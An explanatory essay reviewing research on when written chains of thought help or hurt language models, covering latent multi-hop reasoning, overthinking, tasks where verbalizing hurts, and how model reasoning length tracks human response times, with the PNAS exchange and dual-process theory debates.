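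Apart from recall, the division Sprague and colleagues found has mostly held. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), thinking improves results on the OptimalThinkingBench benchmark in algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but adds little or nothing in 72 domains. Simple factual questions are among the tasks that gain little. This need not contradict Gekhman and colleagues, whose model got only a fifth of the harder set right without reasoning and so had room to improve. Reasoning can't improve accuracy on questions a model already answers correctly, such as the capital of France.

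In *When to Think and When to Look* (2025), thinking helped models answer questions about images in physics and mathematics, but not consistently in literature, history or art. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but lowered scores in 36% to 57% of cases on simpler judgements of whether a review is positive. Thinking doesn't always help with symbolic tasks either. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), it made one model worse at recognizing palindromes and made no difference to another on letter-by-letter tasks that the model could already do almost perfectly.

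### How many facts a model can chain silently

Multi-hop questions test the serial account more directly. To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" without writing anything, a model has to identify Steven Spielberg and then recall his birth year, 1946, within one pass. Some models can do this, but few can handle questions with many more steps.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested open models with their reasoning switched off. They used only chains whose individual facts the model could state correctly. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, and at most 12% of those with four hops or more. When the prompt supplied the facts, with invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory, they answered every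 two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. Kimi, the best of them, answered 81% correctly at four hops and 29% at six.

The most capable commercial models have quickly become better at answering multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and about 10% and 4% for the much older GPT-4. No model did much better than chance at four hops. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't allow users to turn off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and says there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned unseen. Newer models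 may well do better.

Filler helped here too. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Filler shouldn't have helped if models failed only because they ran out of layers. The filler probably helps them recall the individual facts, or search for several at once.

Several studies have looked at why a model that knows both facts may fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the network often identifies the linking item, Spielberg in the example, but its later layers don't use it. One plausible reason is that the computation has already passed the layers where the network would look up Spielberg's birth year. Writing "Spielberg" solves this because the name then goes through every layer.

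Language models seem to learn slowly how to combine facts without writing out the steps. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models could almost always recall a birth year directly. When they had to reach it through an intermediate person, most were close to guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half the questions right. Adding 500 tokens of background text mostly eliminated that advantage. How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models could not combine two invented facts that researchers had taught them, but could sometimes combine one invented fact with one they had learned in ordinary training.

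Written steps would still be useful to a model that learned to chain reasoning steps without writing them out. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can make two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply with the same number of written steps.

### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

None of this explains why writing out steps would lower accuracy. People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. To see whether models do too, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on versions of six tasks where psychologists had found this effect, with and without a chain of thought.

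| Task | Finding in people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize strings that follow a hidden grammar | Looking for rules or verbalizing can hurt | Accuracy fell in most models |
| Recognize a face | Describing the face first hurts | Accuracy fell in all six models |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | Explaining the labels slows learning | Models needed more than twice as many rounds |
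| Spot a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true hurts | Large gains in some models, losses in others |
| Judge when tilted water reaches the rim of a cup | Imagining the movement beats verbal reasoning | No reliable difference |
| Choose an apartment from many details | Deliberating is worse than being distracted | Mostly gains |

In the grammar task, a hidden diagram of points and arrows generates strings of letters, and people learn from examples which strings fit, often without being able to state the rules. Liu and colleagues gave models 15 examples from one of 100 such grammars and asked whether a new string belonged. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered at once and 64.4% with a chain of thought, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse with a chain of thought. On a subset of the problems, the reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7%, barely better than chance, while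 GPT-4o got 94% without reasoning. The paper's headline loss of 36.3 points is the gap between these two models, because o1-preview's reasoning could not be switched off. GPT-4o's 23-point drop is cleaner evidence because both scores come from the same model.

The face task comes from a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, in which people who described a face were worse at recognizing it afterwards. Liu and colleagues asked models to find a person among five similar faces that all fit the same verbal description. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51% when it reasoned step by step. Describing the faces in words helps little because a list of features can't distinguish faces that share them.

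The third task is to learn the labels of ten vehicles. One feature predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly. When Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder asked people to explain the labels, the participants looked for a general rule and learned more slowly. GPT-4o learned all ten labels in about three rounds when it answered directly. With a chain of thought it needed more than twelve, and often never got beyond eight out of ten, the score from following the 80% rule. Firmly instructing it to match the licence plates removed the loss, so the problem was the strategy it used rather than its ability to reason.

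The prediction failed for the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues trace this to differences between people and models. The people in the contradiction experiment had no training in logic, whereas models' training data contains plenty of it, and step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one set of statements. In the water-pouring task, verbal reasoning could interfere with people's physical experience, which models lack. The apartment experiment showed people 48 statements for four seconds each, more than anyone can remember, but a model can reread them all and add up the pros and cons. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50% to 62% on the hardest apartment choices.

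These explanations are sensible, but a difference between people and models is easy to find once a prediction has failed. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever made them hard for people. Some of the human findings are also less secure than others. Liu and colleagues note that only some grammar studies found that looking for rules hurts, and other psychologists have had trouble repeating the apartment result.

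"Mind Your Step (by Step)" tested whether psychology had helped identify tasks where step-by-step reasoning harms models. It compared its 50 results with 100,000 random samples of 50 drawn from 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues, and no sample had as large an average loss. Its six tasks therefore contain unusually large losses. But the 50 results come from only those six tasks, so they are far from independent, and half of the tasks didn't show consistent harm. Psychology was useful for choosing where to look, but predicting the outcome also required knowing why thinking had hurt people and whether that reason applied to a model.

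### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Accuracy can also fall when a chain of thought goes on too long. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a model that got 82.2% of questions right with 385 tokens of thinking on average and 87.3% with 1,100, but only 70.3% when the researchers pushed it to about 16,000. Other researchers have found a similar rise and fall in accuracy and call the decline overthinking. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that merely wastes tokens from reasoning that replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

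Further reasoning can lower a model's accuracy when most of its answers are already right. Suppose that each additional stretch of reasoning corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If half of its answers are right, another stretch raises accuracy to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 57.5%. If 90% are right, it lowers accuracy to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%. With repeated stretches, accuracy approaches 80%, where corrections and new mistakes balance. Accuracy should therefore fall first on easy questions, where it starts high. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found this pattern, with losses starting at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. The same reasoning would also explain why accuracy rises before it falls, if a model makes most of its possible corrections early on.

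In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show where longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. It often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. In another task, models predicted students' grades, and longer reasoning shifted them from sensible assumptions to misleading details. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

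The researchers tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the other, they collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer. The second method gives weaker evidence, because a long answer may be a symptom of confusion instead of its cause. With five distractions in the question, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model fell from 70% to 30% as answers got longer under the second method, but it did not fall under the first. Claude Opus 4 got worse under both. The distractions had little effect on OpenAI's o3, and longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests.

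Ambiguity seems to make overthinking worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. On ambiguous questions, the models searched widely and corrected themselves unhelpfully, and limiting thinking tokens helped. The models also often worked backwards from the answer options to find reasons for one of them, much as people do after choosing cards in Wason's task. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking improved answers to questions about social intent but sometimes led models to abandon a correct first answer to trick questions about everyday physics.

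### Hops, proof, rival strategies and many variables

Psychologists have proposed several features of a problem that might call for deliberation, and a designer might use them to decide when a model should reason. The evidence that these features predict when reasoning helps a model is uneven.

The number of hops in a question is the best-supported sign that step-by-step reasoning will help, particularly when each hop needs the result of the last and the model must recall the facts itself. Greenblatt found that models were better at adding up several recalled numbers than at following a chain of the same length, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in serial steps. But the number of hops is a poor guide when the prompt contains the facts, since current models can chain two or three of them without writing out the steps. That may be why Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from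 step-by-step reasoning on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. Step-by-step reasoning can also help with a one-hop question if the fact is hard to recall.

**Proof.** There is less evidence about whether a demand for proof matters. Sprague and colleagues found moderate gains on formal logic, but the models had to give only a conclusion, not a proof. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models without extended thinking did better on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading that the paper says mostly rewards recognizing familiar argument structures. A written proof is itself a series of steps, so a model that has to produce one will write them whether or not it reasons first. Heit and Rotello had people judge the same arguments for proof and for plausibility, but none of these experiments on models made that comparison.

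Competing answers or methods are a sign that a problem is difficult, but more reasoning doesn't reliably resolve the difficulty. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a chain of thought helped models avoid the tempting wrong answers to problems like the bat and ball, but ChatGPT models still solved most of them when told to give the shortest possible answer. Later reasoning models sometimes change approach repeatedly without reaching the right answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research in which wrong answers contained 418% more changes of approach than right ones. Models may change approach because they are stuck, so this doesn't show that switching causes the errors, but it suggests that a model that keeps switching may gain little from reasoning longer.

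**Many variables.** Halford's relational complexity, the number of things one must relate in a single step, remains almost untested in language models. The apartment task involves many details, and reasoning mostly helped, but a model can score and add the details one at a time, which keeps each step simple. More reasoning hurt when models had to count an apple and an orange among irrelevant numbers, a task that also involves many details. The effect of reasoning in these two tasks depended on whether the details were relevant and whether the model could deal with them separately. A proper test of Halford's idea would vary how many things a step relates while keeping the number of steps and the amount of text the same.

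## Whether models think longest where people do

A reasoning model usually writes a chain of thought before every answer, but the chain is much longer for some problems than for others. If it is longest on the problems that take people longest, models and people may be responding to the same kinds of difficulty, although nobody trained the models to imitate human timing. Psychology could then help predict how much reasoning a model will need. That wouldn't settle when a model should reason at all, or whether the extra reasoning is worth the computation.

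### Seconds and tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT tested whether models think longest on the problems that take people longest. They gave both the same problems, timed the people, and counted the models' reasoning tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they did not time the models because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on how much work it does.

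The study used seven tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) later reused the human data and give the sizes in the table.

| Task | What people had to do | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Calculate | 84 | 60, for both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | Calculate | 84 | |
| Syllogisms | Judge deductive arguments | 32 | 24 |
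| Logical consistency | Judge whether statements fit together | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Combine comparisons, as in transitive inference | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in short everyday stories | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles | Infer how coloured grids change, and apply the change to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts in all |

Among problems of the same type, DeepSeek's R1 model tended to write longer chains of thought for those that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 over the seven tasks, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across tasks, the correlation between people's average time and the average token count was 0.97. Arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and the ARC puzzles the most.

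Fedorenko called the convergence striking because developers only want models that answer correctly and don't care whether they do it as people do.

### What the two correlations show

The lower correlation is more informative because it compares like with like. At 0.57, it implies that a straight-line relationship with token counts would account for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The true match may be closer, since response times also include slow reading and lapses of attention, which no model could predict. If 70% of the variation in a set of average times reflects real differences between the problems, even a perfect predictor would correlate with them at only √0.7, or 0.84. Noise probably matters for the arithmetic averages, which come from about ten answers per problem.

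However, part of the match is unsurprising, because anything that adds in steps, including a person with pencil and paper, needs more steps to add three numbers than two. The correlation shows that R1 writes more on problems people find harder, but the reasons can differ between tasks, and some are less interesting than others.

The higher correlation, 0.97, rests on only seven points, each an average over many problems. Averaging can hide complete disagreement between people and models over which problems within a task take longest. The table gives an invented example with three problems per task.

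| Task | Seconds for a person | Tokens for a model | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 3, 4, 5 | 110, 100, 90 | 4 seconds, 100 tokens |
| Syllogisms | 15, 20, 25 | 550, 500, 450 | 20 seconds, 500 tokens |
| Grid puzzles | 60, 70, 80 | 1,850, 1,750, 1,650 | 70 seconds, 1,750 tokens |

In this example, the model writes least within every task where the person takes longest, a correlation of −1. Yet the task averages all work out at exactly 25 tokens per second of the person's time, so the correlation across tasks is 1. R1's correlations within tasks are positive, unlike this model's. But its high correlation across tasks mainly shows that redrawing a coloured grid is more work than a sum for both R1 and people, which is unsurprising.

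Han-yu Wang compared people's times on the ARC puzzles with the output of several models. The rank correlations were between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models, which is weak but well above chance, and −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a separate chain of thought. So merely producing text in response to a puzzle does not create the match within tasks.

R1 reasoned about every problem, and the study measured only how long it did so, so the results don't show what starts deliberation. De Varda and Fedorenko say the match doesn't mean models have recreated human intelligence. They still want to know whether models represent problems as the brain does, and whether models will be able to solve problems that require world knowledge their training texts don't spell out.

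### The letters in PNAS

In 2026 the journal printed three critical letters, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike, giving the example of a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel 200 kilometres than 100, but we can't infer from this that cars have wings. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not claiming a shared mechanism, only a regularity in how much work different problems demand, which they thought deserved an explanation. This seems a fair answer, although it gives up the most exciting reading of the result. A shared ordering of problems could reflect the problems more than how people and models solve them.

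Vankov and colleagues questioned whether reasoning tokens measure thinking. If the tokens reflect necessary work, a model that writes fewer of them should make more mistakes, much as people did when Prystawski and Goodman hurried them through the five-lights task. But changing the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long chains for trivial questions such as 2 + 2. They concluded that reinforcement learning may have taught models to be wordy in a fixed pattern without teaching them to match their effort to what a problem needs.

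The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Accuracy can't rise much on problems that a model already gets right, and Han-yu Wang had to drop arithmetic from the comparison of right and wrong answers because every reasoning model was already at ceiling accuracy. The effort setting may also have changed too little to have an effect, which Hu and Wang later checked. De Varda and colleagues replied that chains of thought do matter for accuracy and that their length rises with several kinds of complexity.

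The example of 2 + 2 is harder to explain away. Hu and Wang attribute the long chain to a minimum length, above which chains grow with difficulty. That would preserve the correlations, since adding a fixed number of tokens to every chain leaves an ordinary correlation unchanged. But a person remembers that 2 + 2 is 4. A model that writes a paragraph about it has failed to make the choice between recalling and calculating that Reder's participants made in under a second. Writing longer chains on harder problems can't make up for that, because choosing whether to calculate and adjusting how long to calculate are separate abilities.

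Yueqing Hu's letter raised a third doubt, that the chain of thought may be scaffolding, which steers the model towards an answer without recording how the model reached it. Some evidence supports this. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps in leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half of them barely hurt performance. Gekhman and colleagues also found that repeating "Let me think." many times improved recall, which shows that text can help even when it contains no useful information.

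De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of a chain can measure how much thinking a model does even if the text doesn't describe that thinking accurately. People's spoken accounts of their reasoning are unreliable too, but we don't conclude that their response times are meaningless. De Varda suspects that the actual computation happens in some abstract form that isn't language, because chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. The reply works for the correlation, because if unnecessary steps make up half of every chain, the ordering of problems stays the same. It also means that token counts measure how much computation a model uses, which may be much more than the problem needs.

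### The effort setting as a ceiling

Hu and Tianhong Wang then tested whether effort changes how well models match people. They ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles, which other researchers think depend more on vision than language. More effort might improve the match, if a model that works harder reflects the structure of problems more faithfully. The match might instead peak at medium effort, if models think too little at low effort and too much at high effort, or it might not change.

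The correlation between models' token counts and people's response times did not change with the setting. Within tasks, the correlations between the logarithms of the two ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, with an average of about 0.51 at every setting. Across the six tasks, the correlation was 0.89 each time. Hu and Wang conclude that reinforcement learning fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only caps it. On this view, raising the limit from 2,000 tokens to 4,000 makes no difference if the model would stop after 300.

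Hu and Wang's evidence for a stable match is weaker than the identical figures make it look, because the setting barely changed the length of the chains. They warn that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to change the token counts, which is more or less what happened for arithmetic. Chains for logical consistency and relational reasoning, which were longer to begin with, changed somewhat more.

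Their measure would also have missed the most obvious way for an effort setting to work. Suppose that high effort multiplied every chain by some number k. Since

log(k × tokens) = log k + log(tokens)

each point would move up by the same amount, and the correlation with human times would be exactly the same as before. A setting that worked perfectly, doubling or tripling the model's reasoning on every problem, would look identical to one that did nothing. Only a setting that changed the *relative* lengths could affect the match. A ceiling could do this by cutting off the longest chains, but we can't learn much about that from chains that rarely reach it.

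The statistical tests were also inconclusive. Hu and Wang's Bayes factors were between 0.41 and 0.43, which means the data were a little over twice as likely if effort had no effect as if it had one. The usual threshold for moderate evidence is three times. "Effort as a ceiling" is a reasonable description of gpt-oss on these tasks, but Hu and Wang tested only two models, both from that family, so it may not apply to other models with an effort setting.

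### Where a sum gets harder

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are better evidence that the match is real. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways, with the problems written both in digits and in words: addition versus subtraction, no carry versus a carry, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. People took longer on the harder problems in all eight comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The two models wrote more on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons.

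Those 48 comparisons are 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings that hardly differed, so the count exaggerates the evidence. A model that wrote more about longer questions would also pass some of the tests, because three numbers take up more room than two. Carrying is the most useful case because it doesn't lengthen the question: 27 + 15 requires carrying and 21 + 15 doesn't, but both are the same length. Carrying slowed people on sums in digits (p = .007) but not reliably on sums in words (p = .26). The larger model showed the same pattern, with longer chains for carrying in digits at every effort setting. The smaller model did not show this pattern.

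A fixed habit of wordiness is unlikely to produce this pattern, so the pattern counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation. It also weakens Yueqing Hu's own scaffolding objection, because the length of the scaffolding would have to follow fairly fine details of the sum. The difference between digits and words is less certain. One result can be significant and the other not even when the two don't reliably differ, and Hu and Wang don't report a direct test of the difference.

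### Judgements with no right answer

In arithmetic, the longer chain of thought may just be the correct procedure written out. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, chose a task with no procedure to follow. He showed 1,854 American adults a policy on hateful conduct and pairs of invented social media posts, and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break the policy. Each person judged 15 pairs. Davidson removed implausibly fast and slow answers, which left almost 30,000 pairs, and had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 judge the same pairs.

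People took slightly longer over the pairs on which models used more tokens. When a model's token count rose by one standard deviation, people took a little over a second longer on decisions that typically took about 11 seconds. People took 4.5 seconds longer when both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one. All three models also used more tokens on these pairs, by about 60% of the typical token count for Gemini, 100% for o3 and 280% for Grok.

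Davidson built the posts from randomly chosen features, so the similarity of the slurs must have slowed the decisions, rather than longer posts or stranger topics. Gemini was the only model whose reasoning he could read. Its reasoning typically stated that both posts broke the policy, then turned to the user's identity, the topic or how many people had engaged with the post. He interprets this as a switch from quick rules of thumb to slower deliberation.

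De Neys's model would predict that people decide more slowly when two options seem equally bad, because their uncertainty is high. Models in which support for each option builds up to a boundary would predict the same slowing without a switch to deliberation. The three language models were set to reason on every pair, so only the amount of reasoning could vary. Davidson suggests a practical use that doesn't depend on a switch, in which moderators could send the cases with the longest reasoning chains to a human reviewer, treating them as close decisions.

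### How training makes or breaks the match

The match depends on how a model learned to reason. Developers often produce a cheaper reasoning model by distillation, training a student model to imitate the chains of thought of a stronger teacher model. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), by Yueqing Hu and colleagues, tested students on the six tasks. Its title contrasts two Chinese sayings, one about a man who copies the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets his own, and the other about indigo dye, which is bluer than the plant it comes from.

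The student models still wrote long chains that looked like reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers. The share of variation accounted for fell from about 41% to 12%. The researchers conclude that a model learns where to spend effort through reinforcement learning, by finding out for itself which attempts succeed, and can't learn this by copying the results.

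That is plausible, and it would resemble how chess players seem to learn when a position deserves more time. But student models are usually smaller than their teacher models, and Hu and Wang found that the smaller gpt-oss model also matched people less well on arithmetic. To separate the effect of size from that of training method, researchers would have to compare models of the same size trained in the two ways.

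Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, found a similar failure in models trained to solve mazes. The models learned from records of A*, a standard algorithm that searches for the shortest path by trying the most promising squares first. The number of operations A* needs is a precise measure of a maze's difficulty that doesn't depend on people. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of a model's chain of thought was only loosely related to that number. When the two did correlate, the mazes were close to the training examples, which suggests that the model was approximately recalling how long such records tend to be.

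Palod takes this as a warning against treating length as a measure of effort in models such as R1. The warning is fair, but these small models learned by imitating finished records, as distilled students do, without being rewarded for reaching the exit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about imitation than about reinforcement learning. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can learn what long reasoning looks like much more easily than it learns when it is needed.

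### Registering difficulty and spending effort well

Han-yu Wang distinguishes difficulty registration, which is responding differently to harder problems, from deliberation allocation, which is how a person or model distributes further work after meeting a difficulty, including when to give up. The PNAS study measured difficulty registration. A designer also needs to know about deliberation allocation, which could differ between people and models even if the same problems took both of them longest. For example, two students may agree about which exam questions are hard, but one gives up on the hopeless ones while the other writes pages on them.

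To compare how people and models allocate their thinking, Wang compared right and wrong answers to the same problem, because hard problems both take longer and produce more errors, and a raw comparison would mix a problem's difficulty with how it was handled. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed attempts ran about 26% longer than successful ones. This difference between people and models was highly reliable (p < .001) and held up under several other analyses.

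The pattern was the same on the intuitive reasoning task, though the human result was not statistically significant (p = .087). It did not hold on relational reasoning. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both, and a difference between people and models appeared only in a joint analysis of the 58 problems they shared. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so these results are weak evidence.

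Failed chains also differed in wording from successful ones of similar length. They contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hmm", on the ARC puzzles, and more repeated wording on relational reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that reasoning models' errors on questions about what other people believe clustered among the longest responses, especially on the hardest set of questions.

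We should expect failed attempts to last longer than successful ones when solvers search until they find an answer, because success ends an attempt early. If each solver has a 20% chance of finding the solution in each minute and gives up after five, successful attempts last 2.6 minutes on average and failed ones always last five. If 60% of solvers instead give up after one minute, successful attempts average 2.1 minutes and failed ones 1.9. Enough people quitting early could therefore produce the human pattern, whether or not people are better than models at knowing when to quit.

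Quitting early can be wise if the person sees no way forward, but it can also be lazy. We can't tell which from the data, because the published records don't identify the participants. Conscientious people may both take longer and solve more puzzles, which would produce the human pattern even if nobody judged well when to stop. Some of the extra time on successful attempts may also have gone into clicking, since people had to build the answer grid by hand and those who gave up didn't have to finish colouring it. Adjusting for the number of edits to the grid cut the time difference between successful and failed attempts by about half.

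The model data have a similar weakness. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison is between one model's success and another's failure on the same puzzle, and doesn't show what a single model does over repeated attempts. The four models with the most data also solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate chain of thought, gave longer answers when it was wrong on the relational task, so reasoning models are not the only ones that write more when they fail.

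Wang explains the difference with the cost-benefit rule. Thinking for another minute takes a person time and effort, but a model has no such deterrent unless its training supplies one. If training rewarded long responses for their length, the model would go on even after its chance of success had stopped rising. So even if a person and a model rated a puzzle equally hopeless, the person might give up while the model continued.

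### Whether the extra tokens are worth having

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models can come to use tokens sensibly without any penalty for writing them. Their models saw a set of trials and had to infer which of several candidate variables determined the outcome, given a list of possible logical rules. The researchers made the problems harder by adding variables and trials. The number of possibilities to check grows quickly as variables are added. If two variables matter, there are 10 pairs to check among five candidates and 190 among 20.

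As the problems grew, ordinary models told to write out their reasoning and trained reasoning models both moved from checking everything to more analytic methods. Ordinary models did worse when the rule was "exactly one of the two" or "both or neither", but reasoning models did not. Such rules are awkward because neither variable is useful alone. If the outcome occurs when exactly one of two switches is on, you can't predict it from the first switch without knowing about the second. This is close to what Halford means by having to relate several variables at once.

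The researchers call the change of method compelling evidence that models come to use resources rationally. The change is certainly adaptive, but a model could abandon exhaustive checking because it had learned that long checks go wrong, without taking any account of how much computation they use. Rational use in Russell and Wefald's sense also requires stopping when another step isn't worth taking, and a change of method on larger problems doesn't show whether models do that.

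Han-yu Wang proposes an experiment that would. Researchers would assign the same model and problem to different token budgets at random, collect repeated answers, and estimate

p(correct | do(B = b), model, problem)

which is the chance of a right answer when the experimenter sets the budget B to b. The "do" marks the difference from simply observing long and short chains. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, long failures would be the price of a policy that succeeds more often overall. If it levelled off while the chains kept growing, the extra tokens would be waste.

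Research so far suggests that the answer depends on the problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 on multiplication. R1 was always right with numbers of up to six digits, whatever the length of its chain of thought, and almost always wrong with numbers of more than twelve digits. On several problems from a hard mathematics competition, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Length can affect accuracy only on problems that are neither easy for the model nor beyond its ability, so a model that wrote most on the hardest multiplications would think longest where people find the problems hardest, but would waste most of its reasoning.

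*Critical Thinking* (Lee, 2025) examined what determines the best length, the number of tokens at which a model is most likely to be right. The problems had a known structure in which something moves from state to state as instructions arrive, like a ball under shuffled cups. The best length increased with the number of moves to follow (shuffles) but did not depend on the number of possible states (cups). The researchers used this to predict the best length for new problems, and accuracy improved consistently when they discarded answers whose reasoning chains were too long or too short. The models had sometimes produced answers of roughly the right length for a problem's difficulty, but not reliably.

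## How far the System 2 comparison carries

Models tend to write longest on the problems that take people longest, and a popular explanation is that written reasoning is a machine version of System 2. As Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, recent surveys describe the progress of reasoning models as a shift from System 1 to System 2. People who use the comparison seldom set it out as an argument, but it would run roughly as follows:

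1. People have two ways of answering, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate.
2. Language models also have two ways of answering, directly or after written reasoning.
3. Models' direct answers resemble people's intuitive answers, and their reasoned answers resemble people's deliberate ones.
4. So what psychologists know about human deliberation can help developers decide when a model should reason.

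Psychologists have disputed the claim about people for decades, and the claims about models are newer and less well tested.

### Whether people have two kinds of thinking

In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, Keren and Schul (2009) questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. They objected that speed and effort vary by degree, that the features of each system don't reliably occur together, and that nobody has shown the two systems working independently. Evans and Stanovich concede much of the objection about features. They answer the one about degrees by distinguishing types of thinking from modes. A person can apply a rule in working memory slowly and carefully, quickly and casually, or anywhere in between, and they count all of these as modes of Type 2 processing. A continuum of effort is therefore compatible with two types of thinking, but it isn't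 evidence for them.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argue in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* that people can follow the same rule intuitively or deliberately. A fielder running to catch a high ball adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, usually without knowing it. Sailors learn to use the same cue deliberately, turning if another boat stays at a constant angle, because that means the boats will collide. On this view, the important question is how people select a rule. The task and the person's memory narrow the options, and the choice among them depends on how hard each rule is to apply, how much attention and motivation the person has, and how well they expect the rule to work.

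Evans and Stanovich rightly reply that two different mechanisms can both follow rules, just as a pocket calculator and a child can follow the same rules of addition. But this only answers the objection and is not evidence for two mechanisms. For that, they cite the experiments with deadlines and memory load, brain imaging, and differences between individuals.

In the imaging studies, different brain areas are active when people judge an argument by its logic and when they judge it by whether they believe the conclusion. The neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman argued that if deliberation were only more of the same process, the same areas should just become more active. This is suggestive, but a single process that draws on working memory for hard problems could also activate extra areas. The evidence on individuals has a similar weakness. People with higher cognitive ability solve more trick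 problems, and the link largely disappears when a familiar setting makes Wason's card problem easy. That fits a theory in which deliberation uses a limited resource, but it also fits Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's account, since they expect people with less attention to spare to use simpler rules.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh renewed the criticism in 2018, arguing that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control go together. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes their analysis of the bat-and-ball problem. People can't control their first answer, since no experiment has made them think of 8 or 13 cents instead of 10. But the answer is intentional, because it doesn't come to mind unless the person means to solve the problem. It therefore combines lack of control, usually listed under Type 1, with intention, usually listed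 under Type 2.

Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson answered that this criticism attacks an outdated theory, and that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates two types of thinking. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature that doesn't correlate with any others can't predict anything. They also quoted recent passages in which their opponents still described the types with the old lists of features.

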